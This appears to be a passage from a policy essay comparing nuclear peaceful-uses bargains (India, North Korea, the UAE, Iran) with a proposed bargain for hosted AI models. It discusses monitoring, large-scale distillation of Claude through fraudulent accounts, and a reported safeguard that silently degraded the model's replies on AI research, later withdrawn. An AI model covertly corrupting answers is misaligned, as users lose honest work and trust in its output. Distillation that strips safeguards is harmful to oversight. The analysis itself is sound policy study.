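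The new system was to be phased in from the autumn. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule was still the default for Fable in November. Eligible customers could temporarily use the model without storage for their own internal work, but live filters still checked every request.

This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password. It would not work for an AI bargain without changes, because a state that broke its promise would receive the evidence against itself. The warnings would also have to go to someone outside the state, and the state would have to be prevented from deleting the logs before anyone had checked them.

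**Neutral auditors** could receive the warnings and read the flagged conversations instead of the supplier's staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, compared with 5% for treaties between two states. Governments find it harder to dismiss such inspectors' findings as politically motivated.

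RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a possible model for the auditors' legal powers. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate the models. Its powers cover models, not customers' conversations, but they come from a published law, whereas the US order of June 2026 on previewing new models uses a classified threshold. Auditors would still see secrets, and some might work for a foreign intelligence service. Recipients could ask for the right to reject individual auditors, as states can already reject individual IAEA inspectors.

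**Summary statistics** would reveal less. Each month the supplier could report how many requests each ministry sent, what general kinds of work they involved and how many the filters blocked. Such a report would probably show large-scale copying, which involves huge numbers of similar requests, but not a small team that asked a few dangerous questions. The recipient would also have to trust that whoever sorted the requests had not kept the text.

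**Encrypted processing** could hide requests from the supplier altogether. A secure enclave can run the model and a misuse filter together, releasing only the answer and any warning. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running, so both sides can confirm that nobody has replaced the filter. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which according to Willing also monitors safety without keeping customers' requests. But when a filter makes a mistake, nobody can look at the conversation and correct it.

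A workable arrangement might use encrypted processing for everyday requests, give the supplier only statistics, and let an auditor open a flagged conversation if the recipient disputed the warning. This would address much of the confidentiality problem, but none of these methods would reveal the defence ministry's hidden cluster.

### The reactor behind India's 1974 test

The bargain would fail, even with perfect monitoring, if the benefit itself gave recipients the capability they had promised not to acquire. India's first nuclear test is the best-known example from the history of nuclear technology.

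In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. The reactor started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. India promised to use it for peaceful purposes, but the agreement predated the IAEA and did not provide for international inspections.

India also built its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, which was separating plutonium from CIRUS's spent fuel by the mid-1960s. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device that probably contained about 6 kg of this plutonium, less than the IAEA's significant quantity. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept such an explosion as a peaceful use, but the 1956 agreement did not state this restriction.

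To build a bomb, India needed a reprocessing plant and engineers who could design a weapon, as well as the reactor. Similarly, copying a hosted model takes chips and the skill to train a second model on its answers. Suppliers can't rely on these requirements for protection, because the states most likely to want their own model are also the most likely to be able to train one.

### Distillation on a large scale

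In distillation, a developer gives a strong model many tasks, saves its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. If the answers include the strong model's reasoning, the weaker model can learn to imitate the steps as well as the conclusions. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who secretly distill a supplier's model in violation of its terms.

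On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million requests and answers with Claude. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* notes that Google also published evidence of such campaigns.

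In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September its count for Alibaba was more than 151 million exchanges over a longer period. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the September figures, which the table combines with those from February.

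| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
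| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the accusations, naming six Chinese companies and describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". In June Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, had told the Global Times that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

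Tian is right that the technique is common, but that does not address the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts. The campaigns show that determined developers could obtain enormous numbers of answers from Anthropic, which did not offer Claude in China and was trying to keep them out. A recipient with lawful access would find this easier. The campaigns do not show that recipients would cheat on a peaceful-uses bargain, because none of these companies had signed one.

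### How much ability the answers carry

The number of exchanges does not show how much ability a copier gained. The American agencies wrote that distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary gives no figures. Anthropic said its own experiments had produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and work as an agent, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. EconoTimes points out that none of these disclosures measures how much of China's overall progress in AI came from distillation.

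In a test DeepSeek published in January 2025, distillation transferred most of the advantage of its own model R1 to a smaller model. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's open-weight models, with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. It solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers.

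Other abilities may transfer less completely than mathematical ability. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, which makes bad examples easy to discard, and DeepSeek had access to all of R1's reasoning, which American suppliers try to withhold for their own models. A copier also follows the supplier's releases, so it can't easily overtake the supplier. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

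The most worrying result for an AI bargain is Anthropic's finding that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the copied answers contained little about either. This is possible because copying improves the model's general reasoning. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. A supplier could therefore block every dangerous question and still help a recipient build a dangerous model.

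Limits on the size of training runs would not prevent this. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had 10,000 tokens and the developers used each example twice, the training would take about

6 × 32 billion × 16 billion ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This is less than a third of the 10²² that Scher and colleagues would allow without approval, and would take about two days on 16 H100 chips. An agreement would therefore have to restrict training on a model's answers, as well as the size of training runs.

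Inspectors could not enforce that restriction by counting answers the way they count kilograms of plutonium. 10,000 civil servants sending 20 requests each a day would collect 800,000 answers in four days. Anyone can also copy a stored answer without leaving the gap in the accounts that removing plutonium would. The supplier would have to look at what kinds of answers a customer was collecting, which brings back the confidentiality problem.

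Suppliers can make their answers less useful for training. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99% while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. If that reduction applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the equivalent of 1.5 million to 15 million would remain, still more than DeepSeek used. However, each answer would probably be less useful if it contained less of the model's reasoning.

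### Help with AI research

A recipient can also use a hosted model for engineering work without training anything on its answers. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, to create tasks for training them and to study new designs. This leaves no copied answers for an inspector to find, and the recipient keeps the improved software if the supplier ends access.

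Anthropic tried to limit such help when it released Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's technical documentation, which described safeguards against using the model to develop frontier language models. Unlike the filters for hacking and biology, these took effect without any notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

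The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to questions about subjects such as chip design. Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers (Willison, 2026). The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A supplier in an AI bargain would have good reason to impose similar limits. But if the limits were secret, officials would not know whether a poor answer was a mistake or a deliberate restriction, and might stop trusting the model for other work. Open limits would avoid this, but would need careful drafting. A filter broad enough to block most of the help that a secret programme needs would also take away part of the peaceful benefit, because much of the code for training a model to read X-rays is also used to train general-purpose models.

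## Statistical studies of nuclear aid and weapons programmes

The sixth premise is that taking the deal makes states more restrained than they would otherwise be. Most countries never built a bomb, whether or not they received civilian nuclear help, so political scientists have compared many countries over several decades to see whether those that received more help were more or less likely to seek weapons.

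Their results conflict, partly because nuclear aid can affect a state in three ways:

- It can raise the state's ability to build weapons, by training engineers or supplying materials and plants.
- It can change the state's wish for weapons. A new nuclear industry may lobby for a bomb, or may oppose one in order to keep its foreign trade.
- It can give the state something to lose, so that the threat of a cut-off deters it.

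A researcher who records only whether a state started a weapons programme sees only the net effect of nuclear aid. If aid made a programme 40% more likely by adding skills, but the fear of losing the aid made it 29% less likely, the two effects would cancel out (1.4 × 0.71 ≈ 1) and aid would appear to have no effect.

### Five studies of five kinds of influence

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines agreements in which one government offers another peaceful nuclear cooperation. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) covers more dangerous transfers, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studies the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) compares countries with and without nuclear power. *Supply to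 Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) examines whether offers of technology persuaded states to sign non-proliferation agreements.

| Study | Evidence | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 bilateral agreements, 1950–2000; statistical tests and short case studies of India and Pakistan | Starting a weapons programme; getting the bomb | Both more likely, especially for states under threat | An agreement may deliver little or nothing |
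| Kroenig | 156 countries, 12 of them recipients, 1945–2000; hazard models and matching | Getting the bomb | Risk about eight times as high | Only three recipients got the bomb |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical cooperation; statistical tests | Pursuing weapons | More likely with aid on the fuel cycle | States choose which help to ask for |
| Miller | 6,198 yearly observations of countries, 1954–2000; logistic regression | Starting a weapons programme | No significant effect of nuclear power | Only about 15 programmes started |
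| Gibbons | Evidence including case studies | Joining the NPT and related agreements | Offers of technology helped persuade states | A state can join without giving anything up |

Fuhrmann makes the broadest claim, that even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. If he is right, the promise of technology in Article IV spreads the ability that the rest of the NPT is meant to contain. Four scholars, including Kroenig, responded in the same journal a year later (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*).

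However, agreements are a poor measure of how much help a country received. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. A government that is considering a bomb also has a reason to sign as many agreements as it can.

Brown and Kaplow's finding concerns aid on the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) describe it as extending the earlier work on transfers between governments. As an international agency, the IAEA probably has less freedom than a government to favour its friends, which removes one possible distortion. But member states choose what help to request, and one that wanted a bomb could request training close to what it needed.

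### Help with the hardest part of a bomb

Kroenig counted three kinds of help as sensitive: assistance with designing or building weapons, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, and assistance with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He left out reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges. His hazard model estimates the risk that a state without the bomb gets it in a given year, comparing states with similar wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political systems and trade.

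Sensitive help multiplied that risk by about eight, though the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly two to 28 times. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, those with help had a little over four times the risk of those without. Industry mattered more than help in both comparisons. In the full sample, states above a threshold of steel and electricity production had about 31 times the risk of states below it.

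Of the 12 recipients, only China, Israel and Pakistan had the bomb by 2000. Kroenig's result did not change when he dropped any one of these three, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when he dropped any two, which left only one recipient with the bomb.

Much of this help was also military. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. The finding is good evidence that a state gets a bomb sooner if someone gives it the most difficult parts, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a supplier that helps it generate electricity and withholds those parts.

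A footnote in Kroenig's article is more relevant to the peaceful-uses bargain. He tested whether states that had ever received foreign help building a research or power reactor were more likely to get the bomb. These states were less likely to get it in every version of the model, and in some versions the difference was statistically significant. He suggested that one of the NPT's grand bargains, in which states give up the chance of weapons in exchange for help with basic research and energy, "may be paying off".

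Kroenig's finding conflicts with Fuhrmann's claim about reactors, but they measured different things. Kroenig asked whether a state had received help with a reactor and later got the bomb, while Fuhrmann counted agreements and also looked at which states started a weapons programme. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the bargain, because many states received help without promising much. India, for example, counts as an aided state even though its Canadian reactor was not inspected. A proper test would compare states offered help on condition of restraint with similar states that received the same help unconditionally.

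### Countries with nuclear power

For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether a power reactor was running or under construction, and whether the country began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. Miller counted a country as pursuing them if it took a serious step, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials or the development of equipment with no civilian use.

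In a given year, 0.17% of countries with a running reactor started a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% of countries without one. Counting reactors under construction as well reverses the order: 0.51% of countries with a reactor running or under construction started a programme, compared with 0.20% of the rest. These percentages imply that about 15 programmes started in the whole period, only one of them in a country with a running reactor. That country was Argentina, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

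Countries with reactors also tend to be rich and industrialised, which makes weapons easier to build. Miller adjusted for this with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others constant. He ran nine versions, combining three measures of nuclear power with three sets of other factors. Nuclear power lowered the odds of a weapons programme in seven of them, but the effect was not significant at the usual 95% level in any.

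In one version, which counted reactors under construction and adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds were 40% higher for countries with nuclear power. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that an effect is hard to detect when events are this rare, but argues that a strong link between nuclear power and weapons should not produce mostly small, negative estimates. This is a fair argument against a large effect, but he could easily have missed a moderate one in either direction.

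Having nuclear power did not clearly help states finish a bomb either. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that pursued weapons while they had a nuclear power programme have succeeded, as have three of the eight that pursued them without one. North Korea is hard to classify, because its power reactors never got beyond the early stages of construction. Moving it from the second group to the first changes the success rates from 44% and 38% to 50% and 29%.

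Both researchers checked their results against other people's data. Miller repeated his analysis with two other lists of weapons programmes, then with only the years after 1968, and still found no significant effect once he allowed for industry and wealth. Kroenig added sensitive help to two earlier teams' models and found a significant effect in both. These checks guard against an odd choice of dates or definitions, but they draw on the same historical cases. By Miller's count, political scientists have reported more than thirty significant predictors of proliferation. With so few weapons programmes to explain, some are probably coincidences.

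### How selection can create or hide an effect

Suppliers don't give out nuclear aid at random. States that want weapons may seek it, and suppliers may prefer recipients they consider safe. Either tendency can mislead a researcher who compares states that received aid with states that didn't.

In a hypothetical group of 400 states, 80 are eager for nuclear weapons, and half of these start a weapons programme. The other 320 are content without them, and only 5% start one. Of the 400 states, 100 receive nuclear aid.

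| Who receives aid | True effect of aid | Programmes among the 100 aided | Programmes among the 300 unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 eager and 80 content states, chosen by lot | None | 14 (14%) | 42 (14%) |
| 60 eager and 40 content states, because eager ones seek it | None | 32 (32%) | 24 (8%) |
| 100 content states, because suppliers choose them | None | 5 (5%) | 51 (17%) |
| 100 content states, because suppliers choose them | Doubles the number that start | 10 (10%) | 51 (17%) |

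Aid that has no effect appears to make a weapons programme four times as likely when the states that seek it are already eager for weapons. It appears to prevent programmes when suppliers choose states that are content without weapons. In the last row, aid makes programmes more likely but still appears to prevent them.

Kroenig found in *Exporting the Bomb* that strategic considerations mattered most for sensitive help, and that suppliers were more likely to give it to states with which they shared an enemy. A state with a dangerous enemy already has a reason to want a bomb, so this pattern would make sensitive help appear to have a larger effect on weapons programmes than it does.

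Civilian suppliers also had strategic motives, and in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* Fuhrmann found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided them. This suggests that they didn't deliberately choose safe recipients. They could still have chosen safe ones by accident, if they favoured allies that a nuclear power already protected.

If researchers could see which states were eager, they could solve the problem by comparing eager states only with each other, because half of them start a programme whether or not they receive aid. Statistical controls are meant to approximate this by comparing states with similar rivalries and alliances. Kroenig also matched each observation of an aided state with the most similar observation of an unaided one. Before matching, aided states were in a long-running rivalry in 76% of observations and unaided states in 27%. After matching, the shares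 were 77% and 74%, and the estimated effect of sensitive help rose from eight times to about 13 times.

Matching can adjust only for measured differences between countries, so it can't account for a secret decision to build a bomb. Pakistan launched its weapons programme in January 1972, but in Kroenig's data it first received sensitive nuclear help in 1974. That help can't have caused the decision to seek a bomb, though it may well have sped up the work.

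Miller looked at weapons programmes that began a year after the reactor, which deals with this simple kind of reversal but not with a government that planned both from the start. Sweden, for example, began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for making weapons. Kroenig compared states that already had weapons programmes. This accounts better for the wish for a bomb, since they all had it to some degree, though the most determined may also have tried hardest to get help.

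### Ability, wish and the fear of losing supply

The evidence that nuclear aid increases a country's ability to make weapons is strongest for sensitive help and weaker for everything else. Miller accepts that nuclear power raises a country's technical capacity, but even that is open to dispute for poorer countries. Hymans (2011), drawing on the case of Yugoslavia, argues that civil cooperation may often hamper the growth of a developing state's capacity to make weapons.

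None of these studies directly measured whether states wanted weapons, and a state needs both the desire and the ability before it starts a programme. The order of events gives a little evidence about desire. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started to pursue weapons, so nuclear power can't have given them the idea. Another 28 countries had nuclear power programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. In Japan, the nuclear industry seems to have discouraged a weapons programme. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japanese industry officials opposed even considering a bomb because it might affect their reprocessing plans.

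Miller's own argument is about deterrence. He thinks nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, because it attracts attention and gives other countries something to cut off. Between 1945 and 2000, states pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had a nuclear power programme, and in 8.9% if they did not.

Those figures cover only states that went ahead despite the risk of sanctions. They show that the risk was real, but not that it deterred anyone, because states that were deterred would not have been sanctioned. For evidence of deterrence, Miller turns to particular countries. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled their fuel. South Korea, which faced a similar threat,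 also gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s.

This is the best evidence in any of the studies that dependence can produce restraint, but it comes from favourable cases. Both governments also relied on American protection, and Washington threatened to withdraw that as well as the fuel. Miller uses the cases to test whether his explanation is plausible, not to prove it.

The threat of sanctions had little effect where suppliers applied it inconsistently. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they stopped work on the bomb, so they had little reason to comply.

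Supplying nuclear technology can also persuade states to promise restraint in the first place. Gibbons describes Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, among others, as joining the NPT partly to get nuclear technology, and membership gave them more to lose if they later pursued weapons. Egypt never accepted the Additional Protocol, so the technology secured only part of what inspectors would have liked.

Kroenig found that members of the treaty were less likely to get nuclear weapons. Membership may have restrained them, but selection could explain the result here too, because a state that has already decided against the bomb loses nothing by promising not to build one.

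### What might carry over to hosted models

None of these researchers studied AI, and what follows is inference from how nuclear aid seems to have worked.

The feared harm from nuclear aid came mostly through trained people, materials and facilities. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant was working, and the Pakistanis gained experience they could not have got from blueprints. An API comes with no technicians or equipment, so it should add less to a recipient's ability than a reactor did, although the recipient could still use the model's answers to copy it or get its help with engineering. The warning from these studies applies more to other things a supplier might offer. Joint laboratories and training for engineers resemble the civilian cooperation that worries Fuhrmann, and a transfer of weights together with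 training methods would be closer to the sensitive help Kroenig studied.

The deterrent came from dependence on foreign suppliers, which hosted access may increase. In 2017, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A few American companies hold a similar position in frontier models, but a country that lost access to them could fall back on open-weight models, while Taiwan had no such alternative for its reactor fuel.

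How much a state fears a cut-off also depends on how much it would lose. Miller uses this to explain why small aid programmes seem to raise the risk of proliferation while nuclear power doesn't. A state can manage without an IAEA training course far more easily than without half its electricity. A ministry that uses an API to translate leaflets would likewise lose little if it were cut off. If the comparison holds, hosted access would deter very little in its first years. It would deter more only once much of the economy relied on it, which is also when the objections to dependence would be strongest.

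Nuclear power also made secret work on weapons easier to notice, and hosted access to AI models would mostly lose this advantage. A power programme gives intelligence agencies foreign purchases to follow and buildings and scientists to watch. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons, analysts underestimated the programme 15% of the time if the country had nuclear power and 52% of the time if it did not. But they were hardly more accurate overall about countries with nuclear power, because they overestimated those programmes 48% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. A state that only sends requests to a foreign data centre gives outsiders far less to watch at home. Supervised chips would preserve more of the advantage, but probably also some of the tendency to overestimate.

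The nuclear studies also use an easier test of restraint than an AI bargain would. They measure whether a state pursued or built a weapon, while the AI proposals would forbid an earlier step, training powerful models, which is closer to running an enrichment plant. By Miller's count, 21 countries developed fuel-cycle facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear power programmes. These 21 countries count as non-proliferation successes, but they would have breached a bargain that banned such facilities as well as weapons.

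## Particular deals: North Korea, the Emirates, Iran and AI chips

The cross-country studies leave out who delivered what and in which order, but these details decided how several of the best-known bargains turned out. North Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Iran were all offered reactors, fuel or sanctions relief in return for limits on making bomb material. Since 2023 the UAE has also made commitments to the United States to get AI chips.

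### North Korea: two reactors for a plutonium freeze

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. They contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, more than three times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. The United States considered bombing the site, until former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with an offer to freeze the programme.

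The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to shut the reactor and its reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors, and leave the 8,000 rods in storage. The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first one was running, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. Both sides also promised to move towards normal relations.

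Light-water reactors produce plutonium too, but they run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import. Its own reactors burned natural uranium that it mined at home. Replacing them under the deal would have made the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

The freeze began almost at once. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon with seals and cameras, and American technicians helped pack the rods into canisters. The three frozen reactors produced no plutonium for eight years. By common estimates, they could together have produced about 280 kg a year, or 35 significant quantities.

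The benefits arrived late. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to build the reactors in 1995, but North Korea at first refused the South Korean design. Builders broke ground in 1997 and poured the first concrete for a reactor only in August 2002. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, so deliveries often slipped, and Washington kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000. North Korea caused some of the delay. It landed commandos on the South Korean coast from a submarine in 1996, and Japan briefly suspended its contribution after North Korea fired a missile over the country in 1998.

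These delays also postponed the inspections, because North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the key nuclear parts arrived. That order gave each side something to withhold, but it left the original dispute unsettled while the reactors were behind schedule.

In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was buying equipment for a large centrifuge plant. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had already supplied it with about two dozen centrifuges. An American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang that October. The Americans said the officials admitted to the programme, and North Korea later denied it. The freeze covered only the plutonium plants, but the Framework also committed North Korea to a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled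 out enrichment. A secret centrifuge programme would have broken that commitment, which the inspectors at Yongbyon had no way to check.

In November 2002 the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors in December, and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It then extracted the plutonium from the stored rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. The consortium abandoned the reactors that year, with construction about a third complete, after spending more than $1.5 billion.

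In 2007 American officials said they had only moderate confidence that North Korea had kept trying to enrich uranium on a large scale. In 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. This shows that it pursued enrichment at some point, but not how far it had got by 2002.

The oil cut-off had the same flaw as the cut-off at Tarapur. It was meant to punish a suspected breach over uranium, but it ended the restraint on plutonium, which was working. North Korea also had little to lose by then, because the reactors were years from completion and the oil was the only large benefit it was receiving. The offer of technology may not have produced the freeze on its own. When North Korea agreed to the freeze, it had lost its Soviet patron, its economy was collapsing, and it had come close to a war with the United States.

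### The Emirati promise not to make fuel

The UAE had no reactors and no enrichment plant when it began planning a nuclear industry. In April 2008 it published a policy that ruled out enrichment and reprocessing at home. Its 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States made the policy a binding commitment, and the UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol. If the UAE broke the commitment, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of the material and equipment it had supplied.

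American companies may export reactors and their main parts only to countries with such an agreement. The UAE's agreement didn't oblige anyone to sell it a reactor. In December 2009 a group led by the South Korean utility Kepco won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast. But the design contained American technology, so the South Koreans needed the US government's consent to export it. The four units entered commercial service between 2021 and 2024 and now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

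The UAE also protected itself against a fuel cut-off. In 2012 it signed contracts with six companies in Europe, North America and Russia to supply uranium and process it into fuel. A buyer of frontier AI models could not spread its risk so widely, because most of the best suppliers are subject to one government.

Both sides have kept this bargain, but the UAE gave up very little. Four reactors would hardly justify the cost of an enrichment plant, and there is no sign that the UAE wanted a bomb. It also needed to reassure Washington, its protector against Iran, because the Khan network had used Dubai as a shipping hub. The promise matters more as a limit on later governments, which might want an enrichment plant if a neighbour built one.

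The UAE prepared for that possibility too. A minute attached to the agreement says its terms must be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better agreement, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its own, but the clause doesn't automatically release it from the promise.

The 2015 nuclear deal accepted enrichment in Iran, but it did not trigger the clause because it was not an American agreement to supply Iran with nuclear technology. Even so, Ed Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador told him that the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise, though the UAE has not built an enrichment plant since.

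Saudi Arabia could trigger the clause. It wants reactors but has long refused to renounce enrichment, and in 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said it would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments said they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. Papers that the Trump administration sent to Congress, reported in February 2026, suggested the agreement might allow some enrichment in the kingdom and would not require the Additional Protocol.

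On those terms Saudi Arabia would get more than the UAE by holding out longer, much as India did with the nuclear suppliers in 2008. An AI supplier that wanted states to sign early could offer them a similar clause, but it would then have to give each later concession to every state that had the clause.

### Iran's suppliers

Iran has argued for decades that it must enrich uranium because foreign suppliers have let it down. Its best example is Eurodif, a French-led company. Iran bought a 10% stake in the company and lent France $1 billion towards its plant, but never received any enriched uranium. France repaid the loan in stages, and the two governments did not settle the dispute until 1991.

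Other suppliers also left. A German company stopped work on the Bushehr power station in 1979, when one of its two reactors was mostly built, and Germany later declined to finish it. The United States stopped fuelling the research reactor it had given Tehran in the 1960s and, by Iran's account, kept the money for fuel it never delivered. Argentina supplied replacement fuel in 1993.

Iran was partly responsible for these failures. Its revolutionary government cancelled most of the nuclear programme in 1979, stopped paying its contractors, and asked for the fuel only after changing its mind. Even so, after losing several suppliers within a few years, it had good reason to doubt the next one.

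In 1995 Russia agreed to complete Iran's Bushehr reactor. Under a contract signed in February 2005, Russia would supply fuel for ten years and take back the spent fuel, including the plutonium in it. In 2007 Russia held back the first delivery, citing late payments, but Western officials suspected it was also pressing Iran over enrichment. Fuel began to arrive that December, and the reactor joined the grid in 2011.

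This supply arrangement was close to ideal for preventing the spread of weapons, except that Russia never made the fuel conditional on Iran ending enrichment. The UN Security Council even exempted Bushehr's fuel from its sanctions, so Iran kept the benefit while it expanded its centrifuge plants.

### The fuel swap of 2009 and 2010

By 2009 the research reactor in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes, was running short of fuel again. The IAEA proposed an exchange that October. Iran would send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad, roughly three-quarters of its stock. Russia would enrich it to just under 20%, France would turn it into fuel, and about 120 kg would come back a year or so later.

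Iranian negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but politicians in Tehran attacked it. Iran would have given up most of its uranium stock immediately in return for a promise of fuel from France, the country at the centre of the Eurodif dispute. Iran asked instead to swap the uranium for finished fuel simultaneously, inside Iran. The other governments refused because they wanted to remove enough uranium quickly that Iran would not have the material for a bomb.

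Brazil and Turkey revived the plan in May 2010. Iran agreed to deposit 1,200 kg of uranium in Turkey, which would return it if the fuel didn't arrive within a year. This addressed Iran's fear of losing the uranium for nothing. But Iran's stock had grown to about twice that amount, and Iran had begun enriching to nearly 20% itself. The United States rejected the deal, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

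Having Turkey hold the uranium as a neutral party was a sensible way to settle who should go first. But the arrangement came seven months late, and by then the same quantity of uranium was worth much less as a concession. Limits on AI training or chips would become outdated even faster if the talks dragged on.

### The 2015 deal and the last offers

The nuclear deal of July 2015 let Iran keep enriching uranium, within limits. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich. It promised to enrich to no more than 3.67% uranium-235 for 15 years and to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. In return it got sanctions relief and some help with civilian projects, such as redesigning a reactor at Arak to make less plutonium.

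The IAEA checked the centrifuges, the stocks and the factories that made centrifuge parts, and repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. President Trump still withdrew from the deal in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles, and reimposed American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60%.

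Trade was the main thing Iran gained by accepting the limits, and it lost that trade without having broken them. This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of a change of government ending a benefit that a state had earned. Other suppliers could not fill the gap. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but their companies stopped because they feared losing the American market.

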